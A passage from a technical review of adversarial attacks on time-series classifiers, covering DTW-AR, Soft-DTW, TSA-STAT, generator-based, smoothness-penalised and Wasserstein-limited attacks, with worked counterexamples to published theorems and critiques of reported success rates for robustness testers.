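The difficulty is that DTW is the smallest of many path costs. While one path remains optimal, the gradient of DTW is the gradient of the cost along that path. When a small change in $Z$ makes another path optimal, the gradient jumps. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replace the minimum in the DTW recursion with a soft minimum:

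$$\min\nolimits^{\gamma}(a_1, \dots, a_n) = -\gamma \log \sum_{k} e^{-a_k/\gamma}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary minimum. With a larger $\gamma$, every alignment path contributes to the result, and cheap paths contribute most. If $d$ is the squared difference, the gradient for one value of the altered sequence is

$$\frac{\partial\, SDTW}{\partial Z_j} = \sum_i 2\,(Z_j - X_i)\,A_{ij},$$

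where $A_{ij}$ is the total weight of the paths that pass through cell $(i,j)$. Gradient descent on this term pulls each value towards a weighted average of the values it could match.

Two sequences of four steps have 63 alignment paths between them, and two sequences of fifty steps have more than $10^{36}$, too many to sum over one at a time. Cuturi and Blondel instead use a forward pass through the cost matrix and a backward pass from its last cell to its first, which together give the exact gradient in time and memory proportional to $T^2$.

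That is still a lot of computation for an attack. Heartbeat, one of the datasets that Belkhouja and colleagues use, has 405 time steps, so an attack has to fill 164,025 cells at every gradient step, and they found that CW needed about a thousand steps. A warping window of 10 reduces this to the 8,395 cells in a band around the diagonal.

Their other objection is that the direct attack follows only the optimal alignment and therefore finds only one adversarial example per input. The attack follows a single alignment only when $\gamma$ is zero, because Soft-DTW otherwise averages over all alignments. But an attack that always starts from the original input with the same settings will produce the same example each time. Random starting points, as in PGD, could vary the result, though they would not let the tester choose how the timing changes.

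Soft-DTW is also a flawed measure of distance. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) shows that it can be negative and that, with squared differences, the series closest to $X$ is not $X$ itself. For example, when $X = (0,1)$ is compared with an exact copy, the squared differences sum to 0 along the diagonal path and to 1 along each of the two other paths. With $\gamma = 1$, the Soft-DTW value is therefore $-\log(1 + 2e^{-1})$, or about $-0.55$. Gradient descent from this point raises the first value of the copy and lowers the second, so the term meant to keep the altered sequence close to the original flattens it instead.

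The repair proposed in that paper, which *Soft-MSM* (2026) restates, subtracts each series' comparison with itself:

$$D_\gamma(X,Z) = SDTW(X,Z) - \tfrac{1}{2}SDTW(X,X) - \tfrac{1}{2}SDTW(Z,Z).$$

This quantity is never negative and equals zero when the series are the same. The original series doesn't change during an attack, so $SDTW(X,X)$ is constant and each step needs two Soft-DTW gradients rather than three. Belkhouja and colleagues compared their method with CW on plain Soft-DTW, so their results don't show how well the repaired version would do.

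### The DTW-AR algorithm

DTW-AR avoids the search for the best alignment by choosing an alignment at random before the attack begins. The distance along a path $P$ is

$$dist_P(X,Z) = \sum_{(i,j) \in P} d(X_i, Z_j),$$

and the attacker lowers

$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = f(Z) + \alpha_1\, dist_P(X,Z) - \alpha_2\, dist_{diag}(X,Z),$$

where $dist_{diag}$ is the distance along the diagonal, which compares the sequences step by step. The term with $\alpha_1$ keeps the altered sequence close to the original under the chosen alignment. The term with $\alpha_2$ rewards distance along the diagonal, in order to push the attack away from examples that an additive attack could have found.

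The attack runs as follows.

1. Draw a random alignment path $P$ and keep it for the whole run. (Belkhouja and colleagues leave out paths that pass close to the far corners of the cost matrix.)
2. Set $Z = X$.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every value of $Z$.
4. Move $Z$ a small step against the gradient, and return to step 3 until the step limit.
5. Return the version of $Z$ that had the lowest distance loss, $\alpha_1\, dist_P - \alpha_2\, dist_{diag}$.

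For the attack experiments, Belkhouja and colleagues set $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.5$, $\rho = -5$ and a step size of 0.01, with at most 5,000 steps. Unlike CW, DTW-AR has no constant to balance its two loss terms. On AtrialFibrillation, one of the test datasets, the label loss reached its floor before the distance loss had finished falling, so the researchers saw no need to weight the terms. They suggest using a separate step size for each term when this doesn't happen.

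An alignment path has at most $2T - 1$ cells. For Heartbeat, with 405 steps, the limit is 809 cells, about 200 times fewer than the full matrix and about 10 times fewer than the band with a window of 10. In timing tests, Belkhouja and colleagues found each iteration orders of magnitude faster than one that recomputes DTW, even windowed DTW, but slower than an iteration of ordinary CW.

Minimizing the path distance alone would shift the signal in time. For the spike used earlier, $X = (0,0,1,0)$, the path $(1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (4,4)$ matches the spike at step 3 of $X$ with step 2 of $Z$. At the start $Z$ equals $X$, and the squared differences along the path sum to 2. The sum falls to 0 when $Z = (0,1,0,0)$, which is the same spike one step earlier.

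DTW-AR changes values directly, whereas a time warp changes the positions at which the series is read. If the alignment path moves a spike by three steps, then halfway through the gradient descent the series has two spikes three steps apart, each half the original height. No time warp can turn one peak into two. The label loss also raises and lowers values wherever that brings the target label closer. The result is best understood as noise shaped by the DTW distance, mixed with some re-timing.

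### What the distance term leaves free

The equal weights have a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. At its last step, the path in the spike example matches $Z_4$ with $X_4$ and nothing else, and the diagonal contains the same pair. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$, the two terms for this pair cancel, so the attack can change $Z_4$ by any amount without a penalty from them. The same cancellation occurs wherever the random path runs along the diagonal and a step has only one match.

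Off the diagonal, the outcome depends on $d$. The paper's first theorem uses squared distances, while its appendix gives an unsquared norm for the experiments. For the second step of the example, the unsquared version of the distance loss is

$$0.5\,|Z_2 - 1| - 0.5\,|Z_2|.$$

The distance loss falls as $Z_2$ rises from 0 to 1, so the spike arrives at its new position. Above 1 the loss is constant, so the label loss could raise the spike to any height without penalty. With squared differences the distance loss is $0.5 - Z_2$, which has no minimum. If each step raised $Z_2$ by 0.01, the spike would be 50 times its original height after 5,000 steps, leaving aside any effect of the label loss. Choosing the version with the lowest distance loss would make this worse, because it would select the last version, which has the largest spike.

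With the unsquared norm, such changes are probably limited in practice, because the attack starts from the original and the label loss has no further effect once the target leads by 5. Still, a low distance loss does not guarantee a small DTW distance. A tester can restore the penalty by setting $\alpha_1$ above $\alpha_2$. With squared differences, however, $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.25$ give $Z_2$ a minimum at 2, which is still twice the height of the original spike, so the safest choice is $\alpha_2 = 0$.

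The algorithm also doesn't take the bound $\delta$ from the definition of an adversarial example as an input. It adds a penalty to the loss but doesn't limit the distance, so a tester who wants a limit has to measure each result afterwards and discard those that exceed it. The last step also needs a condition that the tester choose only among versions that the classifier assigns to the target label.

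### A larger set of candidates

Belkhouja and colleagues support the use of DTW by proving, in their Theorem 1, that it gives a strictly larger search space than squared Euclidean distance for the same bound $\delta$. Every sequence within squared Euclidean distance $\delta$ of $X$ is also within DTW distance $\delta$, because the diagonal is one of the allowed paths.

This is true for the shifted spike, but not for every sequence and budget. When the sequences have equal length, every path other than the diagonal matches two neighbouring steps of $X$ with the same step of $Z$. The best value for that step of $Z$ is the midpoint of the two neighbours, which adds half of their squared difference to the distance. If $\delta$ is smaller than half of the squared difference for every pair of neighbours, only the diagonal fits within the budget, and the two sets are identical. For $X = (0,1,0)$,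 this happens for any $\delta$ below $1/2$. For a constant signal, the sets are identical for every $\delta$, since re-timing doesn't change the signal.

By the same argument, drawing the path in advance has an advantage over the direct approach. The direct approach starts at $Z = X$, where the distance along the diagonal path is zero. If neighbouring values differ and $\gamma$ is small, the diagonal stays dominant for small changes, so the attack begins as an ordinary Euclidean one and may remain one. DTW-AR instead starts with a different alignment and moves the signal towards it.

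Belkhouja and colleagues object to a Euclidean limit because it admits sequences that really belong to another class. The DTW set contains the whole Euclidean set, so it admits all of those sequences too, along with others. It also includes every jagged curve that FGSM or PGD could produce within the same squared Euclidean distance, so DTW doesn't solve the problem of jitter. To exclude these sequences, the tester would need a smaller $\delta$ for DTW than for the Euclidean distance. That could still be worthwhile if harmless variants have much smaller DTW distances than Euclidean ones.

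As evidence that DTW fits the meaning of time series better than Euclidean distance does, the paper presents two-dimensional maps of a dataset called SC, in which the classes form cleaner clusters under DTW. The paper also reports the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which is a more direct test. If a small DTW distance reliably meant the same label, the closest training series under DTW should usually have the right one. On Epilepsy it had the right label for 56% of the test sequences, while a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy. The nearest-neighbour figures were 85% on ERing, 75% on RacketSports, 63% on Heartbeat and 38% on AtrialFibrillation. Closeness in DTW is therefore weak evidence about the label on some of the datasets used to test the attack. This doesn't show that DTW-AR changes labels, because the nearest training series may be much further away than an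 adversarial example would be.

### Does the random path become the optimal one?

DTW is the minimum distance over all paths, so the distance along any one path is never smaller. If $dist_P(X,Z) \le \delta$ for the random path, then $DTW(X,Z) \le \delta$. The paper calls this Observation 2, and it is the only theoretical result the method relies on. A tester can use it to check the limit in linear time by computing the path distance rather than the full loss. If the random path stays within a warping window, the same check bounds the windowed DTW distance.

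Theorem 2 is the stronger claim that, once the attack has minimised the distance along the random path, that path is the optimal alignment between $X$ and $Z$ and its distance equals the DTW distance. A small counterexample, not taken from the paper, shows that this is false.

Let $d$ be the squared difference, let $X = (0,1,0)$, and take the path

$$P = (1,1),\ (2,1),\ (3,1),\ (3,2),\ (3,3).$$

The path matches $Z_1$ with all three values of $X$, so the best choice for $Z_1$ is their mean, $1/3$. It matches $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ only with $X_3 = 0$, so both should be 0. The minimiser is $Z = (1/3, 0, 0)$, and its distance along $P$ is

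$$\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + 0 + 0 = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Now take the path $Q = (1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (3,3)$. It skips the cell $(3,1)$, and the distance along it is

$$\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{4}{9} + 0 + 0 = \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

This is less than $2/3$, so $P$ is not optimal. The DTW distance is exactly $5/9$, because the first cell adds $1/9$ to every path's total and matching the peak of $X$ adds at least $4/9$.

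The problem is the right-angled corner at $(3,1)$. A diagonal move can always cut such a corner, which lowers the path distance unless the two values matched at the corner are equal. The theorem therefore still fails if extreme paths are excluded. With the same $X$, the path $(1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (3,3)$ stays next to the diagonal. Its minimiser $(1/2, 1, 0)$ has a path distance of $1/2$, but the diagonal gives $1/4$.

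The unsquared norm from the appendix doesn't help either. For $X = (0,0,1)$ and the path $P$ above, the minimiser is $(0,1,1)$, which has a path distance of 1 from $X$ but a DTW distance of 0.

The published proof equates minimising the sum along a path with minimising every term separately, which isn't possible when one value of $Z$ has to match several different values of $X$. The proof then assumes that the cells of the optimal path must overlap with those of the random path, without ruling out another path with a smaller sum.

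Belkhouja and colleagues also support this with an experiment on ECG200, a dataset of heart traces, in which they recomputed the optimal path as the attack progressed. The optimal path began far from the random path and moved towards it, and the average gap between them, measured by a score called PathSim, approached zero. This is good evidence that the attack imposes roughly the chosen alignment. It can't establish that the paths become identical, because a single cut corner changes PathSim very little (by only 0.005 in a sequence of 100 steps).

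The failure of Theorem 2 matters little to a tester. Because the path distance overestimates the DTW distance, a limit on the path distance may exclude some acceptable examples but never admits one whose DTW distance exceeds the limit. The tester can recover the excluded examples by computing the exact DTW distance once, at the end of the run. But the paper's claim that users have full control over which steps the attack warps is too strong, since the best alignment of the finished example may differ from the one they chose.

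### The attack results of 2022

The main targets were small one-dimensional CNNs. The network under white-box attack had one convolutional layer with 66 filters, followed by pooling and a fully connected layer. A second network, which was not used to create the attacks, had two convolutional layers. On the five multi-channel datasets in the main experiments (AtrialFibrillation, Epilepsy, ERing, Heartbeat and RacketSports), DTW-AR made the white-box network output the chosen target label for every input.

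That result is less impressive than it looks because the attack has no limit on distance and its equal weights leave some values unpenalized, so it can continue until the label changes. A fair comparison with another attack would measure both success rates at the same DTW distance. The network also correctly classified only 40% of unaltered AtrialFibrillation recordings, so success on that dataset is weak evidence of a hidden vulnerability.

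Belkhouja and colleagues also tried the attack on LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step with a memory, and on Transformers. The attack had no access to either kind of network. The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered data and the share of adversarial examples that the model assigned the target label.

| Dataset | LSTM accuracy | LSTM target success | Transformer accuracy | Transformer target success |
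|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26% | 0.97 | 22% | 0.95 |
| Epilepsy | 61% | 0.89 | 61% | 0.85 |
| ERing | 74% | 0.98 | 38% | 0.73 |
| Heartbeat | 73% | 0.65 | 71% | 0.91 |
| RacketSports | 86% | 0.91 | 66% | 0.73 |

Training the models on PGD examples beforehand lowered these rates only slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.93 for the LSTMs and between 0.65 and 0.95 for the Transformers.

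Many of these models were inaccurate even on clean data, so the most informative result is for the LSTM on RacketSports, which classified 86% of clean sequences correctly but gave the target label to 91% of the altered ones. This is a high rate for an attack that must produce one particular wrong label from a model it has never queried. The confidence margin of 5, which CW lacked in the handwriting tests, probably helps.

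The attack could also transfer well because it changed some sequences so much that they came to resemble the target class, and any competent model would then give them the target label. Success rates cannot distinguish these sequences from ones that fool the models. Belkhouja and colleagues use the DTW argument and plots of altered signals to support the claim that the true label stays the same. Judgements from people who know the signals, like those of the cardiologists in the *ECGadv* study, would be better evidence.

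Examples made with a positive $\alpha_2$ fooled adversarially trained networks more often than examples made with $\alpha_2 = 0$. This result also has two possible explanations. Belkhouja and colleagues conclude that the term helps the search find blind spots outside the Euclidean region. But a positive $\alpha_2$ also weakens the penalty on large changes, and larger changes would probably fool more models. Comparing the two settings at equal DTW distance would separate these effects.

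Across all the multi-channel datasets, DTW-AR's success rate fell to 0.5 or below in some cases, mostly against models it had not seen or models with adversarial training. CW, PGD and FGSM did no better on those datasets. Belkhouja and colleagues also report that DTW-AR fooled networks trained to resist CW with Soft-DTW. This shows that the two attacks find different examples, but not which attack needs the smaller change.

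### Later work with the attack

The clearest recent use of DTW-AR is in a paper on defence by Liu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), who ran it against anomaly detectors. These detectors score each stretch of a recording and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An attacker may want to hide a real anomaly or cause a false alarm. Liu and colleagues did limit the attack to a DTW distance of 1.0, which they call generous.

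They measured the damage to a detector called COUTA with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies it finds. The score fell from 0.682 to 0.084 on UCR-1, from 0.575 to 0.253 on SMD, from 0.516 to 0.240 on NIPS-TS-WATER, and from 0.896 to 0.694 on MSL. These results support DTW-AR better than the original success rates do, because they come with a stated distance. But on UCR-1, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the detector's scores rank anomalies above normal data across all thresholds, fell only from 0.987 to 0.846. A different alarm threshold might therefore have recovered some of the lost detections.

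Other attacks use DTW to measure how far they move a series from the original. *TSFool* (2022) reports an average DTW distance of 0.6397 between its altered heart traces and the originals on ECG200, compared with 1.1685 for PGD. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) argues for a broader limit than the usual norms because standard attacks leave visible artefacts in time series. *GENADA* still describes the general task as raising the loss within a fixed ball around the input. Few if any attacks from 2025 or 2026 use DTW-AR's central idea of optimising along a random alignment.

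The direct approach has become easier to build. *Perturbed Dynamic Time Warping* (Sun, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a newer differentiable form of DTW, and the corrected Soft-DTW has been available since 2020. An attack that used either one with a warping window would avoid much of the computation that led Belkhouja and colleagues to use random paths. But it would need random starting alignments to reach the examples that DTW-AR can find, and it is unknown how the two attacks would compare at the same DTW distance.

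## Changing the values through a fitted function or a structured limit

DTW-AR has to optimise the altered values separately for each series. An attacker can instead fit a formula that computes altered values from the original ones, then apply it to new series without further optimisation. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) used polynomials for this in their targeted attack, TSA-STAT (Time-Series Attacks via STATistical Features), which they presented in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*.

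### Fitting a polynomial under a statistical penalty

The altered series is a polynomial in the original:

$$X_{adv} = \sum_{k=0}^{d} a_k X^k = a_0 + a_1 X + a_2 X^2 + \dots$$

The powers and products apply to each value separately. Each $a_k$ is a table of the same size as $X$, so every time step in every channel has its own coefficients. If $a_1$ is 1 everywhere and the other coefficients are 0, the series doesn't change.

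Belkhouja and Doppa do not limit the distance between the two series. They limit the difference between summary statistics $S_1, \dots, S_m$, such as the mean, which they compute for each channel. The attack lowers the sum of two losses. One is CW's label loss for the target label, with a floor of $\rho = -20$ where DTW-AR uses $-5$. The other is a statistical loss:

$$ \mathcal{L}^{stat} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|S_i(X_{adv}) - S_i(X)\big\|_\infty.$$

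It takes the largest change in each statistic across the channels and adds these up. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients, with a step size of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps.

The researchers tested how closely the attack could match each of nine statistics. They kept the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness, which measures asymmetry, or kurtosis, which measures the weight of extreme values. The root mean square is redundant because its square equals the squared mean plus the variance.

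As in DTW-AR, the loss penalises large changes but doesn't rule them out. Belkhouja and Doppa accept examples with a loss below 0.1. If they mean the combined loss, a label loss of $-20$ could offset a total change of 20 in the statistics. A tester should therefore measure the statistics of each finished example.

In the universal version of the attack, one polynomial serves many inputs:

1. Choose a target label and create a polynomial with random coefficients for every label the classifier can output.
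2. Run the classifier on a series from the fitting set. If it already outputs the target label, skip to the next series.
3. Otherwise, take the polynomial for the predicted label, compute the combined loss on this series and move the coefficients one step against the gradient.
4. Continue through the set.

An attacker attacks a new series by checking which label the classifier predicts for it and applying the matching polynomial. WISDM is a movement dataset with three channels, 200 steps and six labels. A second-degree polynomial for it has 1,800 coefficients, and each target label needs five polynomials.

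### A series of four values

Let $X = (0,1,2,1)$, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.707. Suppose the attack has fitted these coefficients:

| Step | $X$ | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_0 + a_1X + a_2X^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The altered values sum to 4, so the mean is still 1. Their squared deviations from the mean are 0.64, 0.04, 1.21 and 0.01, which gives a variance of 0.475 and a standard deviation of 0.689. These two statistics contribute only 0.018 to the statistical loss.

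Applying the same coefficients to $W = (0,2,1,1)$, which has the same mean and standard deviation as $X$, gives $(0.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0.9)$. At the second step, the polynomial lowers $X$ by 0.2 but $W$ by 0.8, because the change depends on the original value. The peak of $W$ is gone, the mean has fallen to 0.875 and the standard deviation to 0.409. A polynomial that preserves the statistics of one series may not preserve those of another, so the universal version needs to be checked on every series it alters.

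### Whether polynomials reach more than added noise

For a single series, polynomials and additive perturbations allow the same candidate adversarial examples under the same constraints. Belkhouja and Doppa are therefore wrong to claim, in their first theorem, that polynomials allow more. Adding the noise $\delta = X_{adv} - X$ reproduces any series $X_{adv}$ that a polynomial produces from $X$. Conversely, the polynomial with $a_0 = \delta$, $a_1 = 1$ and all other coefficients 0 reproduces any noise $\delta$. The two sets of candidates are therefore identical, and so are their subsets that satisfy a limit on the statistics.

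Once $X$ is fixed, the polynomial's change is a table of numbers, like any other noise. It can therefore be a constant perturbation even though it depends on $X$, contrary to the published proof.

The argument does hold when the attacker reuses one rule on many series. At a given time step, fixed noise adds the same number to every series. A polynomial of degree $d$ has $d+1$ coefficients at that step, so it can map $d+1$ different values to any $d+1$ chosen values. A quadratic could therefore turn three series into three separately chosen adversarial examples, provided their values differ at every step, while fixed noise could do this for only one. A universal attack has to work on many more series than that, so a polynomial can't produce a separately chosen example for each, but it still allows more freedom than fixed noise.

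The polynomial can also change the search on a single input. Let $g_t$ be the derivative of the combined loss with respect to the altered value at step $t$. One step of plain gradient descent on the coefficients of a quadratic changes that value by

$$-\eta\, g_t\,\big(1 + x_t^2 + x_t^4\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $x_t$ the original value. For added noise the factor in brackets is 1, but for the quadratic it is 21 where $x_t = 2$. The attack therefore changes high peaks and deep troughs fastest, and might find an example that a search over noise would miss in the same number of steps.

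The experiment on the polynomial's degree fits this account. On WISDM, universal attacks of degree 1 and above fooled the networks more often than attacks of degree 0, which Belkhouja and Doppa treat as added noise. Raising the degree to 3 or more brought no significant further gain. They used degrees 1 and 2 for all other experiments.

### How often TSA-STAT succeeded in 2022

The tests covered nine datasets, six with one channel and three with several. Belkhouja and Doppa built the attack on a small one-dimensional CNN. They tested it on that network, on two unseen CNNs and on networks trained with FGSM, CW or PGD examples, and averaged ten runs. In most cases, the networks gave at least 70% of the altered series the chosen target label. The attack did well in all settings on the movement datasets WISDM and HAPT, but less well on Synthetic Control and on Chlorine Concentration, where it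 did about as well as FGSM.

They also tested the examples on two kinds of recurrent network that the attack had not used, an LSTM and the similar GRU. The table shows how often each network gave the target label.

| Dataset | Number of labels | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder-Bell-Funnel | 3 | 89% | 87% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 3 | 39% | 49% |
| Synthetic Control | 6 | 80% | 71% |
| WISDM | 6 | 50% | 41% |
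| CricketX, Y and Z | 12 | 57–58% | 53–56% |
| HAPT | 12 | 37% | 43% |
| Character Trajectories | 20 | 5.7% | 5.5% |

A model guessing at random among the 20 labels in Character Trajectories would output the target 5% of the time, so the attack achieved almost nothing on that dataset. CW did poorly there too. The Chlorine Concentration results are not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. On the Cricket datasets, guessing would give about 8%, so the attack transferred well.

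Belkhouja and Doppa argue that TSA-STAT is the stronger attack because it still fools networks trained on examples from the other methods. As with DTW-AR, this result doesn't show that the attack makes smaller or less noticeable changes. They offer two-dimensional maps of WISDM and HAPT, rather than human judgements, as evidence that its examples stay close to the originals.

Their case against norms is better. In Chlorine Concentration, some series with different labels are within an $L_2$ distance of 0.3, about the average size of an FGSM change at $\epsilon = 0.3$. On HAPT, CW changed some series by at least 1.5 in the $L_\infty$ norm, and many series with different labels are closer together than that. It would have been natural to check the statistics too, by counting how many series with different labels have almost the same mean, spread and kurtosis.

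### The same statistics with a different shape

All the statistics that TSA-STAT holds steady ignore the order of the values. The series $(0,1,2,1)$ and $(2,0,1,1)$ contain the same values, so these statistics are identical, but the first rises to a peak while the second starts with a drop. Because each step has its own coefficients, the polynomial can produce any such rearrangement. The Synthetic Control dataset, used in the tests, has separate classes for rising and falling trends. Reversing a rising series in time gives a falling one with the same statistics, so the statistical loss would be zero even though the correct label had changed.

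Turning a series upside down can also leave all the measured statistics unchanged. The coefficients $a_0 = 2\mu$ and $a_1 = -1$, where $\mu$ is the mean, reflect every value about the mean. This preserves the mean, standard deviation, kurtosis and root mean square, which make up one of the two sets of statistics that Belkhouja and Doppa used. The other set includes skewness, which changes sign, so the reflection can be detected from it unless the values are symmetric about their mean.

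Many UCR series are already scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so matching the mean, standard deviation and root mean square doesn't distinguish one class from another. Of the matched statistics, only skewness or kurtosis can do so.

Only one of the original nine statistics depends on order, and neither final set includes it. This is autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself. A tester can add autocorrelation back or compare the differences between neighbouring values before and after the attack, since scrambling usually makes these differences much larger. Neither check detects a reflected series, but a tester can identify one by its correlation of $-1$ with the original.

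TSA-STAT is a reasonable choice for testing a system that screens its inputs by summary statistics, or for attacking many series without optimising each one. The attack transforms the input when the attacker reuses the polynomial, but for a single series it is effectively added noise under a statistical penalty. To imitate a badly calibrated sensor, a tester could use the same coefficients at every time step. Each channel would then have one offset, one gain and one curvature, and the polynomial could not scramble the order. The limits on the mean and standard deviation would have to be loose, because calibration errors change both.

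### Networks trained to produce the change

A neural network can replace the polynomial. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* uses an adversarial transformation network, which receives a series together with the gradient of the target label's probability and outputs a complete altered series. Training lowers

$$\beta\, L_x + L_y,$$

where $L_x$ measures the difference from the original series. $L_y$ compares the classifier's output with a desired set of probabilities, in which the target's probability is 1.5 times the largest original one before rescaling. The other labels keep their order, so the network doesn't have to change more than it needs to.

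The trained network also found adversarial examples from series it had not seen, though it still needs one gradient per series, from either the target model or the student that imitates it. The results depended heavily on the target label, so an attack's failure with one target is little evidence that a model is robust. On the dataset Trace, three of the four versions of the attack found no adversarial examples when the target was the first label, but found 9, 3 and 1 when it was the second.

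*GENADA*, from August 2026, needs no gradient at all once its generator network $G$ has been trained. It adds the change

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(G(x)),$$

which can't exceed $\epsilon$ at any step. During training the classifier stays fixed, and $G$ learns to make it output the opposite of the correct label, so this version works only with two classes. The paper describes the setting as one without access to the target model, but this training method needs the target's gradients. A second version trains $G$ to copy a stored set of changes from iterated FGSM, and needs gradients only to create that set.

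The tests used three UCR datasets and three classifiers, with $\epsilon$ between 0.3 and 0.4. The single-pass version changed between 18.5% and 97.3% of predictions, compared with 11.3% to 98.9% for iterated FGSM. The reported rates are the best over several generator designs, yet either this version or a multi-step one beat iterated FGSM in only three of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The largest win was 67.4% against 11.3%, but plain FGSM reached 36.1% in the same case. Iterated FGSM should not do so much worse than plain FGSM, which takes a single step, so the iterated baseline was probably badly tuned. The generators' main advantage is speed, since each new series takes only forward passes through the generator.

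Both networks compute the change from the input, as a universal polynomial does, but neither restricts it to plausible distortions such as those of a real sensor. GENADA adds noise within an ordinary $L_\infty$ limit. Its main version replaces $\tanh$ with the sign function after training, so a single pass moves every value by exactly $\epsilon$, as FGSM does. When the attack fails, the curve therefore shows the familiar level shifts and sawteeth, and the paper reports visible artefacts. Keeping $\tanh$ would allow smaller changes. A generator is worth training when a tester needs thousands of examples or must alter a live signal, but PGD is simpler for a few recordings.

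### Penalties on rough noise

The Smooth Gradient Method (SGM) restricts the shape of the noise instead. It first appeared in Pialla and colleagues (2022), *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks*. A longer study by Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), *Time series adversarial attacks*, gives the objective for noise $r$ as

$$\min_r\; -\mu\, D_{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+r)\big) + \alpha\,\|r\|_2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} |r_i - r_{i+1}|.$$

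Here $f$ gives the classifier's probabilities, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far they have moved from the originals. The last term penalises differences between neighbouring noise values, so a sawtooth receives a large penalty. But a jump of height $h$ adds $\lambda h$ whether it happens in one step or over a hundred, so the noise can still contain sudden level shifts. The measure that Pialla and colleagues use to compare smoothness afterwards is stricter, because it squares the second differences $x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1}$. Before averaging over the series, a sudden jump contributes $2h^2$ to this measure and a ramp over $m$ steps only $2(h/m)^2$, so using it as the penalty would discourage sudden jumps too.

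On 128 UCR datasets, SGM fooled InceptionTime, a strong classifier, about as often as BIM did, and its noise had a smaller $L_2$ norm on most of them. Without the smoothness term, the attack succeeded more often on almost all of the datasets. Pialla and colleagues also trained a small network to tell altered series from originals. Its accuracy was 62.0% for BIM and 54.5% for SGM, where guessing would give 50%. On a dataset of digits written in the air, SGM changed 82.9% of the predictions, but the plotted digits still looked the same.

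Smooth noise can still change a series so much that its original label no longer fits. To check for this without a human judge, Pialla and colleagues classified the original and altered series by their nearest neighbour under DTW. On most of the datasets they checked, most series kept their label, but on three datasets the altered series were all assigned to a single class. The nearest-neighbour test is imperfect, but the noise may have erased the differences between classes in those three datasets.

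SGM adds noise under a better constraint, and it suits smooth signals from slow sensors. If the original signal is jagged, smoothing the noise weakens the attack without making it harder to notice.

### Limits on how far signal mass moves

The Wasserstein distance treats a signal as a pile of mass along the time axis and charges for the amount moved times the distance. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, use it to limit an attack on single-channel series. In one dimension it has a simple form, which compares running totals:

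$$d_W(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i} u_j - \sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j\Big|.$$

Moving the spike in $(0,1,0,0,0)$ one step later gives a distance of 1, and moving it two steps later gives a distance of 2. Squared Euclidean distance and DTW without a window are no larger for the longer delay.

The attack is a version of PGD. After each gradient step, it clips the series to an $L_\infty$ box around the original, then runs a second gradient descent on $d_W$ until the distance falls below the limit. This finds a series that satisfies the limit, but not necessarily the nearest one. Wang and colleagues added the clipping because the second descent is slow and tends to end at a poor solution when it starts far from the original.

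On three sets of heart traces, counting any wrong label as a success, the attack's best success rates were 100% for ECG5000, 74% for ECGFiveDays and 62% for ECG200. As Wang and colleagues loosened either limit, success rose at first and then often fell. A looser limit permits every change the tighter one did, so the fall reflects a worse search rather than a more robust model.

They also report that the attack usually beats ordinary PGD when PGD is given an $L_\infty$ box as wide as the largest change in the Wasserstein examples. This box contains all of those examples, so a thorough PGD search would have done at least as well. The result probably reflects how well each search worked more than the value of the Wasserstein limit.

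The formula also reveals a weakness. If $v = u + \delta$, the original series cancels out:

$$d_W(u, u+\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i} \delta_j\Big|.$$

This limits the added noise using a distance that depends on the noise's running total. A sawtooth that alternates between $+h$ and $-h$ keeps cancelling itself, so over the 96 steps of an ECG200 trace its distance is only $48h$, while raising the whole trace by $h$ gives a distance of $4{,}656h$. The limit therefore allows much larger jitter than sustained shifts. Clipping limits the height of the sawtooth, and Wang and colleagues show that, of two examples at the same Wasserstein distance, the clipped one is less noticeable.

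Treating a change as moving mass also assumes that both series have non-negative values and equal totals. When the totals differ, the distance depends on where the change happens. For example, adding $h$ to the first of $T$ values gives a distance of $hT$, while adding it to the last gives $h$.

A Wasserstein limit makes most sense for signals that represent amounts spread over time, such as counts or energy use, when short delays are harmless but long ones are not. For other signals, a tester should combine it with a smoothness penalty and check for sawtooth patterns and for changes concentrated near the end of the recording.

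### Consistent noise in overlapping windows

Forecasting models often read a recording through overlapping windows, so the same measurement appears in several inputs. If the attacker perturbs each window separately, one measurement can get different values in different windows, which no single altered recording could produce. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore requires the noise at each timestamp to be the same in every window that contains it. The perturbation is still additive noise. The same rule would apply to a classifier that slides along a signal, such as the one in the particle accelerator. A tester can detect violations by comparing the values where the altered windows overlap.

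## Transformations for speech, movement, video, event records and text

The attacks described so far treat a sequence as one or more curves, but many sequences have more structure. A moving body has bones of fixed length, a shopping record consists of separate events, and a sentence consists of words. This structure determines which changes are harmless, so an attack has to respect it.

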